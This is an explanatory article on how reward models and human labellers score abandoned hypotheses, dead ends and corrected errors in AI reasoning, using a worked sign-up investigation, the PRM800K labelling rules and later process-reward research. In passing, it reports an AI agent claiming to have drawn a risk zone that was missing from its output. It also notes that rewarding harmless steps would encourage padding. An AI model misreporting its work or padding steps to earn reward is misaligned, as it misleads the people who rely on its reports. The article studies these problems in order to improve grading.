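# Partial credit for abandoned hypotheses and dead ends in open-ended inquiry

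## What a dead end is, and why it is hard to grade

A dead end is a line of inquiry that an investigator abandons because it does not lead to an answer. A doctor suspects an infection, orders a culture, finds nothing and starts thinking about other causes. A programmer blames yesterday's change to the code and undoes it, but the bug remains. Backtracking means leaving such a line and returning to an earlier point to try another. Each unit of work, such as a line of reasoning, a database query or an experiment, is a step, and the sequence of steps from the question to the final report is a trajectory.

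Teachers, managers and funders have always had to decide what a well-conducted failure is worth. AI has made the question more pressing because developers train AI systems on scores, and must therefore choose a score for ideas that fail. When a known answer or an automatic test exists, they can grade the final result and mostly ignore the steps that led to it. In open-ended inquiry, nobody can check the final result that way, so the grader can only judge the work itself, including its dead ends.

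### An example without an answer key

Suppose an online shop's sign-ups fall 30% in a week, and the shop asks an AI agent to find out why. (An agent is a language model that can use tools, here a connection to the shop's database.) The agent starts with four possible causes. The software that counts sign-ups may have missed some, a recent price rise may have put people off, the sign-up form may have broken on phones, or the season may be slow. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume exactly one of them is the cause.

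| Step | What the agent does | Tracking fault | Price rise | Phone form | Seasonal dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Proposes the tracking fault and plans a comparison with the server logs | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Guesses a column name in the log table and gets an error | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Reads the column list, reruns the query, finds the same fall in the logs and rules the tracking fault out | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
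| 4 | Drops the tracking fault, gives the reason and turns to price | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | Misreads a date, so that the price rise seems to come just before the fall, and blames the price rise | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | Estimates how many sign-ups the price rise cost, on the basis of step 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Finds the misreading, sees that the price rise came after the fall and drops price | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
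| 8 | Reports the phone form as likeliest, leaves the seasonal dip open and lists what it ruled out | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The probabilities are those the evidence supports after each step, so they don't change at step 5, even though the agent is by then more or less convinced about the price. When a cause is ruled out, the probabilities of the others scale up in proportion to sum to 1. For example, ruling out the tracking fault increases the probability of the price rise from 0.3 to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The agent never tests the phone form directly. Its findings all come from ruling things out, and there is still a one in three chance that the phone form is not the cause.

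### Scoring the result and scoring the steps

A language model produces text one piece at a time, with a probability for every piece that might come next, and reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. In the usual loop, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model (a second model trained to predict how good an answer is) scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also use scores without training, as in best-of-N selection, where they sample N answers to the same question and keep the one the scorer ranks highest. A low score for a dead end therefore makes the model less likely to try something similar again when the score is used in training, and in selection it can make a trajectory containing the dead end lose to one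 that only looks tidier.

The scorer can evaluate only the end of a trajectory or every step along it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) calls these outcome supervision and process supervision, and calls a scorer trained with process supervision a process reward model. When each type of scorer chose the best of N solutions to competition mathematics problems, the process reward model picked correct solutions more often. The paper attributes this to credit assignment, since step labels show where a solution went wrong, while a scorer trained only on whether final answers are correct has to infer it.

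Scoring only the result misjudges dead ends in both successful and failed attempts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that if a model goes down several wrong alleys and still arrives at the right answer, training makes all of those alleys more likely too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work yields one number, which training then spreads over every part of it. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes the opposite problem, that a single score for the trajectory penalises the correct steps in a failed attempt. In the sign-up case, the careful check at step 3 and the worthless estimate at step 6 would get the same mark.

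Grading is harder for agent tasks than for mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether models rewarded only for judging a whole attempt correctly also get better at locating the first wrong step. They improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on agent tasks, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. The paper gives a plausible explanation for the difference. Judging a mathematical answer normally requires checking each line of the derivation, while an agent may fail because it omitted something, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, without taking any clearly invalid step.

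### Validity, success and information

Scoring steps still leaves open what makes a step good. Three standards are in use, and people often switch between them without saying so.

Validity-based grading scores a step by whether its claims and actions are correct in context. Success-based grading scores it by whether the trajectory reaches, or is likely to reach, a good final result. Information-based grading scores it by how much the step changes what is reasonable to believe, even when the idea being tested proves false.

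*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "process reward model" for a scorer of validity, meaning step correctness, and others for a scorer of success, meaning the estimated chance of an eventual correct answer. The two can easily differ. Lambert remarks that the usual step labels (incorrect, neutral and correct) need not reflect whether the model is on the right path. A bad argument can also reach a correct answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), treats validity and utility (a step's contribution to the correct answer) as independent criteria. It cites a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which cases of invalid reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

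Success-based grading is especially difficult without an answer key. In a common method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model continues from a given step N times, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. The shop case has no reference answer. If we ran the agent a hundred times from step 4 and, say, sixty reports named the phone form as the cause, that would measure only the agent's consistency. Training a model as the checker doesn't help either, because, as the same survey observes, learned verifiers can enrich a target without changing where it originally comes from.

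The information standard requires a defensible view of the probabilities, but not the answer. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines information gain as the fall in an agent's uncertainty after an action, and distinguishes the gain expected beforehand from the gain realised. Expected gain is never negative for a rational agent, but realised gain can be, since a surprising result may leave an investigator less sure than before. Step 1 is a good plan by expected gain, because the comparison with the logs has a 0.4 probability of settling the whole question and otherwise removes the leading suspect.

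Judging steps by the information they add also catches padding, because a step can be valid and add nothing. An agent could state repeatedly that fewer sign-ups mean fewer new customers, and each statement would pass any validity check. For logic problems, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) calls a step tautological if it follows from the general constraints of the domain alone. It calls a valid step novel only if it is not tautological, does not restate a premise and does not already follow from earlier steps.

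### Four things that people call wrong

Some of the confusion over dead ends comes from the word "wrong", which people apply to at least four different things.

A **false statement** is the plainest. At step 5 the agent says the price rise came before the fall in sign-ups, but it did not. False statements are not always easy to notice. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that analyse data by writing code, and describes "silent errors", where the code runs without raising an error but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent said it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone around some proposed roads. The program saved the image, but the zone was missing from it, and an existing process reward model marked the step correct. The misread date at step 5 is an error of this sort.

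A **reasonable test whose answer is no** contains no mistake. The tracking fault was not the cause, but the agent never claimed it was; it proposed checking the most likely candidate. Steps 1 and 3 together are a dead end in the ordinary sense, which the agent followed and gave up for a good reason.

A **fumble** is a slip in carrying out a sound plan, such as the mistyped or guessed column name at step 2. Qiu and colleagues call these grounding errors and regard them as often necessary, since an agent that has never seen a data file can learn its layout from the error messages. They tested existing process reward models on steps of this kind, taken from trajectories that ended in correct answers, and the models tended to score the steps as though they were fatal. A fumble can turn into a fault if the agent keeps repeating it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of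 agent trajectories with human labels on each step, treats an unavoidable external failure as neutral, but counts it as an error when an agent repeats a failed action without really changing its strategy.

A **line of inquiry dropped without a reason** is the hardest to mark, because there may be no false sentence or error message to point to. If the agent had responded to the failed query at step 2 by writing only that it would look at prices instead, the tracking fault would still stand at 0.4, and the final report would omit the most likely explanation. Checklists of step faults tend to suit other failures. The one in *trajectory-judge* (2026), written for customer-support agents, covers calling the wrong tool, skipping a required step and acting against an earlier observation, and a change of subject doesn't fit any of these well.

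Some training schemes deliberately do not penalise abandoned lines of reasoning. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), on mathematics, penalises only the thoughts in an incorrect solution that are directly responsible for the error. It spares any that do not match the final answer, to avoid suppressing useful ideas that were not fully explored. That seems sensible for mathematics, where an unexplored branch no longer matters once another has produced a proof. It suits elimination less well, because a cause that nobody examined is still a possible cause. A scheme that spares every abandoned thought treats step 4, which gives a reason, the same as the imagined version without one.

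Qiu and colleagues use "dead end" for a state from which the agent cannot recover. Here the term means nearly the opposite, because the investigator gets out and continues the inquiry.

### Judging by what the investigator knew

Whether step 1 was a good idea depends on when you judge it. At the time, the tracking fault was the most likely cause and the logs could test it, but two steps later the step looks like wasted effort.

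Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, found that raters judged the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. They asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 to 3, considering only the quality of the thinking. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

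Twenty students is a small sample, but larger studies have found the same effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Their average rating of the physician's decision was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, found ratings of 1.66 and 0.88. For many people, though, this may be a considered view rather than a bias. Aiyer and colleagues' participants mostly thought that one should take the outcome into account, with average answers above 4 on a five-point scale, although the effect persisted among those who thought the opposite.

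Baron and Hershey accept two legitimate uses of a decision's outcome. An evaluator can use it to infer what the decision maker knew, if there is no direct way to find out, and to learn about the odds in similar future cases. The first use mostly doesn't apply to an AI agent whose trajectory records everything it saw. The second is harder to dismiss, because training is meant to prepare the agent for future cases.

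Language models make the same mistake when they draw lessons from their own work. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) built 256 small worlds in which a recurring task could be done with either of two tools, and the record showed that one was clearly more reliable. In a scripted earlier run, the agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, then a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full log and chose a tool. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller where the log stated that failures were independent. Where it did not, a recent failure might have signaled a lasting fault, so part of the 11.6% is Baron and Hershey's legitimate inference and part is not. An instruction to judge the decision only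 on what the agent knew beforehand reduced the figure to 7.5%.

Looking ahead can sometimes help a grader. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models score single actions in a simulated household, where, for instance, a mug must be heated before it goes on the table. Scores for the necessary first action rose when the scorer could see the rest of the trajectory; for one model the average went from 0.41 to 0.59. The question put to the scorer mattered at least as much. When asked whether the task would succeed, that model gave an average of 0.63 to actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the action had helped, it gave them 0.66 and 0.30 respectively. A small model trained on scores from the "helped" question reached 82.9% success, compared with 72.8% when trained on results alone and 69.3% when trained on scores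 from the "succeed" question.

Looking ahead works there because the household has fixed rules, and what happens after an action shows what it was for. The test contains little that resembles a sound idea with a negative result. Opening an empty drawer would presumably fall among the remaining actions, neither subgoal nor no-op, which averaged 0.44 under the "helped" question. Whether 0.44 is a fair score for opening the drawer depends on how good a place it was to look, judged from before the agent opened it.

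### Where the standards part

In the sign-up case the disagreements concentrate on steps 2, 3, 5 and 7.

Step 2 fails on validity because the column does not exist. By the success standard, this error hardly matters because the next step repairs it. The step yields no information about the sign-ups and only a little about the database, which the agent could have learned more easily by reading the column list first.

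Step 3 scores well on validity and better on information, because it rules out a cause that had a probability of 0.4. Its score on success depends on what it means for a step to contribute to the answer, and Lee and Hockenmaier describe two readings. If it means raising the chance of a correct answer, step 3 should score well, though in the shop example nobody can count how often a correct answer follows. If it means being part of a correct solution, step 3 may earn nothing, because an agent could have tried the form on a phone straight away and found a fault there without opening the logs.

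Step 5 is false and doesn't change what the evidence supports, so it earns no credit for validity or information. But the agent's confidence in the price rise jumps from about a half to near certainty, and a grader who carelessly measured information by the agent's certainty, instead of by what the evidence warrants, would record the largest gain of the investigation so far. Scoring by the result also rewards step 5 if the judge likes the final report.

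Step 7 corrects an earlier error and lowers the probability of the price-rise hypothesis from 0.5 to zero. Fan and colleagues' rules count the step as fully correct, but Lightman and colleagues' labels stop at the first mistake, so step 7 would get no mark. Under the success standard, step 7 raises the chance of a good report, but much of that rise only makes up for the fall at step 5. An agent that had read the date correctly would have eliminated the price rise at step 5 and saved two steps. If step 7 earns full credit and steps 5 and 6 carry no penalty, an agent that misreads the date and then notices scores at least as well as one that reads it correctly the first time.

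## Human labels for mathematical steps: PRM800K

Much of today's practice in grading steps goes back to PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human labels on single steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Researchers were still training on the dataset in 2026, though *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses only the solutions, not the labels. OpenAI told its labellers to give credit for sensible ideas that lead nowhere. It also decided to stop labelling each solution at the first mistake, and later work has followed that decision more closely than the instruction on credit.

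### Credit for a sensible wrong direction

Lightman and colleagues define three labels. A step is neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it meets those conditions and makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, so a true remark can be negative if it makes no sense at that point.

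OpenAI's written instructions for phase 2, the main round of labelling, are more generous to dead ends than the literal definition of a positive step, under which a line of reasoning that the solver later abandons may not count as progress towards the solution. A step earns the top mark, "Great", if it is correct, takes no more than about 30 seconds to verify, fits what came before and is insightful, meaning that a smart person might reasonably try it. A step in an ultimately wrong direction can still count as insightful if the direction was not obviously wrong from the start. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover when an attempt fails.

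The middle mark, "Okay", is for correct steps that add nothing, such as restating the problem. "Bad" covers false statements, gibberish and arguments too poorly explained to check without pencil and paper. It also covers steps that lead into an immediately obvious dead end or make the solution go in circles. A dead end can therefore earn the best mark or the worst, depending on how obvious it was when the solver entered it. Baron and Hershey asked their students to make the same judgement.

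Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them towards one path. This matters for dead ends because a labeller who had seen a worked solution could easily mistake any departure from it for an error.

The instructions also cover persistence. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000. Writing out 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on is rated Great at first, because it helps to reveal a repeating pattern. Somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power, writing another line becomes stalling, and the rating drops to Okay. This is close to the information standard, because a step loses value as earlier steps make it redundant.

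A reward model trained on these marks could give a high score to a solution that contained false starts. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, the solver must find an odd integer t between 0 and 23 for which t × (t + 2) leaves remainder 1 on division by 23. The solver works out that (t + 1)² must leave remainder 2. It tries t + 1 = 3, which fails, then t + 1 = 5, which gives t = 4 and fails because 4 is even. It then takes the negative root, gets −6, and adds 23 to get 17, which is correct. The reward model ranked this solution first among 1,860 attempts, of which about 6% were correct. Lightman and colleagues hand-picked the example, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

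### Two ways of collecting the marks

In phase 1, which produced about 40,000 of the labels, labellers rated several candidates for each step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, the labeller could write a step. Lightman and colleagues report that solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that were reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress.

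*Excerpt from OpenAI's PRM800K process supervision dataset* (Birch-san, 2023) reproduces one phase 1 record. The problem asks how many two-digit numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 (the answer is 12). The labeller gave +1 to the proposal to plug in numbers and see what happens, and to trying n = 1 and then n = 2. Three of the next candidates proposed trying n = 3, and each got 0. Eventually the labeller wrote the next step by hand, telling the model to carry on until it reached a three-digit number. The exercise took about 18 minutes. The marks are noisy, since a candidate that calls 26 a three-digit number got 0 when it should have been negative.

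Nobody trained the solution-writing model on these marks, so it can't have produced the loops to earn credit. They came from a procedure that let a solution continue on steps that were merely harmless. Rewarding harmless steps in training would give a model an incentive to produce them.

For phase 2, OpenAI generated whole solutions in advance and ended each labelling task at the first negative step. It mostly chose solutions with wrong final answers that its current reward model rated highly, because it expected to learn most from those. The share of solutions ending in a correct answer fell from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2.

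A labeller could still reward the model for abandoning a sensible approach that had not worked out, provided that no false statement came before. Recovery from a mistake the labeller had noticed got no label, because labelling ended at the first such mistake. Labellers did rate some alternatives to the mistaken step, but those show what the solver should have written there, not how to recover afterwards. The phase 2 instructions allow a Great step to point out an earlier mistake that nobody had noticed, but a correction could earn that rating only if the labeller had missed the error.

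Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first mistake for practical reasons. They wanted a straightforward comparison between training on final answers and training on steps, and labeling later steps would have given step supervision a larger advantage. Stopping also kept the labeling costs of the two methods similar, because without an easily checked answer, judging whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. Neither reason implies that the later steps are worthless.

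### What happened to the neutral marks

The neutral label let OpenAI put off deciding how to treat ambiguous steps. Lightman and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the probabilities of all three labels, and made that decision only when combining the probabilities into one score per solution. They tried counting neutral steps as positive and as negative, and scored each solution by either the product of its step scores or the lowest one. The four versions picked a correct solution for between 77.4% and 78.2% of the 500 test problems, a difference of about four problems. The researchers used the best version, which counts neutral steps as positive and multiplies the step scores, so a restatement of the problem counts as a success just as a real insight does.

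Multiplying step scores also penalizes dead ends, even those that get top marks. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias against solutions with more steps. If a reward model gives every step a 98% chance of being correct, a ten-step solution scores 0.82. Adding ten equally sound steps on an approach that failed lowers the score to 0.67, so best-of-N selection would pick the solution without them.

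### Later versions of the instructions

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended step labels beyond mathematics to subjects such as law, biology and history. The team had a language model read 84,098 worked answers to multiple-choice questions and find the first bad step in each. Their prompt adapts OpenAI's definitions. It still accepts a step in the wrong direction if the approach is logical, and still allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake. But its list of bad steps includes "dead ends" in general, where OpenAI's included only immediately obvious ones. Under this prompt, a logical approach that fails could therefore be marked either good or bad.

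Converting the labels into training data removes most of the remaining distinctions. Zeng and colleagues give 1 to every step before the first bad one, whether it was good or merely acceptable, give the bad step −1, and discard the steps after it. A sensible step in the wrong direction gets the same score as a platitude.

Their quality checks are more worrying for open-ended inquiry. On a sample of 30 questions, they agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the answers it had marked faultless and 70% of those it had marked faulty. When they removed the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt, the figures fell to 7% and 62%. They removed the two together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed, but in open-ended work only the definitions would be available. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, later trained a small reward model on these step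 labels. It located the first error in 77% of the faulty answers but passed only 36% of the faultless ones. Errors in the labels may explain some of that, but a grader that rejects so many faultless answers would be hard on dead ends.

OpenAI's labellers were supposed to judge whether a step's direction looked sensible at the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a labelling prompt that encourages judgement from hindsight instead. The labelling model sees the steps that come after the one it is judging, and is told to mark that step "incorrect" if later steps had to correct a flaw in it, including a misleading direction. A reasonable idea that the solver tried and dropped could easily fit that description.

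### The first error as a definition

The first-error rule is older than PRM800K. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), labellers marked the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. A major mistake was either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Under that definition, even a true step is a major mistake if the solver has to backtrack from it.

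Later papers turned the rule into a claim about what correctness means. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue this most fully in *ProcessBench*, a test of how well models find errors in mathematical solutions. If a solver calculates x = 2 when x is really 3, the next lines may follow the rules of algebra perfectly but use the wrong number, so it is hard to say whether they are correct. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) also labels steps only up to the first error, because the correctness of later ones is hard to define. Jia and colleagues hold that later steps inherit the error. They label the whole solution so far rather than the single step, so once it contains an error, every longer version of it is wrong too. Both Zheng and colleagues and Jia and colleagues cite Lightman and colleagues on this point, although Lightman and colleagues gave the practical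 reasons above for stopping at the first error.

The argument from x = 2 is sound for steps that use the false value, such as step 6 of the sign-up investigation, whose estimate rests on the misread date. The correction in step 7 doesn't depend on the misreading being true, so whether it is correct is as clear a question as whether step 3 is. The rule still covers steps 7 and 8, although the argument for it doesn't apply to them.

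*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) tries to formalize the definition, but its version fails when a solver can backtrack. Its two axioms are that the final answer is correct if every step is correct, and wrong if any step is incorrect. From these it derives that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. But a solver that can backtrack may notice almost any blunder and take it back, so almost any blunder can appear in a correct solution and therefore count as correct. The misread date would count as correct because a sound report followed it. The paper does concede that a later step need not depend on every earlier one.

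Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix, noting that a later step may correct an earlier mistake. They suggest that their method could, in principle, draw the reasoning as a graph of linked statements, delete whatever the solver has withdrawn, and score only what remains. A step that lowers the estimated chance of an error is an improvement, one that raises it introduces an error, and one that leaves it about the same is neutral. In the sign-up case, step 5 would lose credit and step 7 would regain it. Step 3, the careful check of the logs, would probably be neutral because it adds a true finding to reasoning that had no error in it. This scoring would therefore reward corrections but probably give no credit for a well-chosen test with a negative result.

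Annotators often disagree even about where the first error is. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and gave them reference solutions, but still had to discard about 30% of the solutions being labeled because too few annotators agreed. Among the faulty solutions the researchers kept from the hardest set of problems, the first three annotators had agreed immediately on only 47.8%.

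Potato's annotation tool, described in *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, uses the first-error rule by default, even though it is built for labelling the work of agents. The annotator clicks on the first wrong step, and the software marks all earlier steps correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. The documentation recommends this mode for people who assume that an error is unrecoverable. Neutral marks are available only in the other mode, where annotators judge each step separately.

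*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule as a training reward. If a solution has the wrong final answer, a process reward model finds the first error, and the steps before it can receive a partial reward. The steps from the error onwards receive zero, which becomes a penalty once the training method subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts. If the final answer is right, every step gets full credit.

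This does protect sound work in failed attempts, including any sensible dead end before the error. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. They also had the model try 30 competition problems 32 times each. On eight problems, every try failed, but the model reached a correct answer at least once when it restarted from the sound opening steps of those failed attempts. It got 32 new tries from each opening, so some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts.

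Without an answer key, however, the method needs someone to judge the final report first. If the judge accepts the sign-up report, the method reverts to scoring only the result. If the judge rejects it, the method penalizes the correction at step 7 as much as the misreading.

### The sign-up case under the phase 2 rules

Under the phase 2 rules, a labeller might mark the sign-up investigation like this:

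| Step | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans to test the tracking fault | Positive | A sensible idea, and not an obvious dead end |
| 2. Guesses a column name, gets an error | Neutral | A failed query that makes no claim about sign-ups |
| 3. Rules the tracking fault out | Positive | Correct, easy to check, and removes a leading cause |
| 4. Drops it, gives the reason, turns to price | Positive | Sets a direction for what comes next |
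| 5. Misreads the date and blames the price rise | Negative | A false statement |
| 6–8. Estimate, correction and report | None | Labelling ended at step 5 |

The dead end scores well here, with three positive marks and one neutral. The mark for step 2 is doubtful, because OpenAI wrote the labelling instructions for mathematical solutions, which contain no failed queries, and a strict labeller could call the guessed column name wrong. Labelling would then end at step 2, and the check at step 3 would get no mark.

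The mistake in step 5 is easy to miss. A labeller who doesn't open the price records may well mark steps 5 and 6 as reasonable, then give step 7 the top mark for pointing out the mistake. Step 7 earns credit for the correction only if the labeller missed the mistake earlier.

The bigger problem comes when a reward model trained on such labels chooses between reports. Suppose it gives 0.95 to every sound step and 0.05 to a false one, then multiplies these scores together. Even if it rates steps 6 to 8 as sound, the full investigation scores about 0.03, and no later step can raise that, because each one multiplies the total by a number below 1. A second agent takes steps 1 to 4 and then stops, reporting that the price rise is the likeliest remaining cause, at even odds. That fairly states the evidence so far, and the report's five steps score 0.77. The reward model picks this second report,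 even though it names a cause that the first agent went on to rule out.

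## Marking recovery after an error: error propagation and error cessation

Multiplying step scores gives the sign-up investigation a low score because nothing the agent does after step 5 can raise the total. That matters a lot for models that reason at length, because they keep making mistakes and catching them. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to map 1,260 reasoning traces in mathematics, science and argumentation. They report about 19 checks of a recent step and 6 checks of a finished answer per trace. When a model openly corrected a statement, the correction was more likely to be valid than the original. In reasoning models, most erroneous steps were not used to derive the final answer.

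### Two rules for the steps after a mistake

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels every step 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and uses two rules for steps that follow a mistake. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or bringing in a new approach, even if its own arithmetic is correct. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the earlier mistake or starts a new approach that contains no error.

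One of their labelled solutions concerns five runners and asks who had the second highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6, but at step 5 the solver divides time by distance and gets 0.625. Step 6 ranks the runners using that number and puts Carla second. At step 7 the solver considers whether it misread the data and confirms the ranking. At step 8 it rechecks every division and makes the same mistake. At step 9 it finally recognizes that 4 divided by 2.5 can't be 0.625 and moves Briana into second place. Steps 1 to 4 get a label of 1, steps 5 to 8 get 0, and steps 9 to 11 get 1. Labels that stopped at the first error would have covered five of the eleven steps.

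The rules give no credit for a check that misses the error, even if checking was sensible. They are also coarse. Step 6 gets 0 because its ranking depends on the slip, even though it also contains three correct speeds that are unaffected by it.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids having to mark the steps after the first error by discarding them, whereas Yang and colleagues ask what each of those steps depends on.

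The "new approach" clause doesn't require the solver to retract the error. This does little harm in mathematics, because a fresh derivation can be correct regardless of the earlier mistake. It matters more in elimination, where a false finding can affect which explanations remain. Suppose the agent never reopened the price records after step 5 and went on to test the sign-up form on a phone. The rule would mark that test correct, even though the false finding about the price stayed in the record as a rival explanation.

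### How existing scorers treat repaired work

Before training anything, Yang and colleagues tested whether existing process reward models had trouble with repaired solutions. They built two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one in which every step was right and one in which the solver made mistakes and then corrected them. The models had to classify each solution as correct or incorrect, and the table gives the share they classified correctly.

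| Scorer | No errors | Errors later repaired | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 98% | 88% | 10 |
| Skywork's | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| MathShepherd | 79% | 27% | 52 |

Every solution was correct, so every rejection was a scoring error. The best scorer rejected 2% of the clean solutions and 12% of the repaired ones, while the worst rejected 21% and 73%. In best-of-N selection, a scorer like that would tend to discard solutions that correct an earlier mistake, and using it as a training reward would make such solutions rarer.

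Some of the drop may come from length and unfamiliar style rather than from the repair itself. Solutions with false starts are probably longer, and the long reasoning chains in this study had many more steps than those in the public datasets that developers use to train such scorers.

### A scorer trained on the rules

To label training data, Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 as a judge, a language model that marks another model's work, and put both rules into its instructions. People with university degrees who inspected its labels accepted both the mark and the reason 96.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The inspectors had the correct answer and read each judge's reasons alongside its marks, which may have made them more likely to agree. The labelling produced 1.7 million samples, enough to train a reward model with 7 billion parameters.

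On a test of single steps, the new scorer reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best baseline. F1 combines precision, the share of steps passed by the scorer that are sound, and recall, the share of sound steps the scorer passes. Qwen's scorer was too lenient, with 97% recall but only 63% precision, while Skywork's was too strict, with 35% recall and 94% precision. The new scorer had 81% recall and 85% precision. The test favored the new scorer, because o1 helped to label both its training data and the test set, while the baselines had learned other labeling conventions.

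The new scorer ranks a solution by the score at its last step, so an error that the solver has repaired need not count against it. In picking the best of 64 solutions to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500, it chose correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best scorer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a harder competition, it tied with MathShepherd at eight correct answers each.

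A further comparison suggests that the rules contribute less than these results imply. Yang and colleagues trained another scorer on the same solutions, but cut the labels off at the first error. It chose correctly on 78.0% of MATH500 problems, against 79.2% for the version with full labels. When they gave the cut-off version extra solutions until it had as many labels as the full one, it also reached 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the full version got seven problems right and the cut-off version with extra solutions got five, a gap too small to settle much. Labelling past the first error gets more training material out of each solution, but this test gives little evidence that a scorer learns anything different from the extra labels.

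### Labels that depend on who continues

Yang and colleagues also examined the common practice of labelling a step by whether continuations from it reach the known answer. They had two models label the same 1,000 solutions this way, and the models agreed on only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell as the solutions got longer.

Recovery explains part of this. A false step can still lead to the right answer if the continuing model notices the mistake, so the label partly measures how well that model corrects errors. Weak models also cause sound steps to be marked wrong because they can't finish the problem. The procedure takes a lot of compute as well. Labelling about a million steps took some 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. In best-of-64 selection on MATH500, scorers trained on the judge's labels reached 78.6%, and scorers trained on continuation labels for the same solutions reached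 76.0%.

### A correction as evidence against an earlier step

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps the continuations but changes how they are counted, using a method called reflection-aware label correction. A judge model checks each continuation that reached the right answer for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being evaluated. If it finds one, that continuation no longer counts as a success for the earlier step. In one example, a solver factorising 10,101 treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. A scorer trained on the raw labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and one trained on the corrected labels gave it 42.6.

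The corrected labels agreed better with human labels and raised the scorer's average F1 on *ProcessBench* from 30.4 to 44.3. A second stage, in which the scorer replaces labels that differ sharply from its own predictions, raised it to 57.4. *ProcessBench* only tests whether a scorer can find the first error, so these gains don't show whether the scorer gives credit for recovery.

The two methods are compatible when the mistake is real. When the agent withdraws the misread date at step 7, the correction earns credit for step 7 and is evidence against step 5. It is right to count the backtrack both ways, because step 5 was false and step 7 corrected it.

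A judge could wrongly mark down an abandoned step that contained no mistake. In step 4 the agent turns to the price rise, which is sensible when its probability is 0.5, and in step 7 the agent drops it. Since the noise-aware judge counts a "misleading direction" as a flaw, it could mark step 4 down because of evidence the agent didn't yet have. Yang and colleagues' rules don't require judging steps in hindsight, but the people who inspected their labels learned to count "incorrect reasoning directions", such as misreading the problem, as errors. A judge could interpret that phrase broadly enough to include a good idea that failed.

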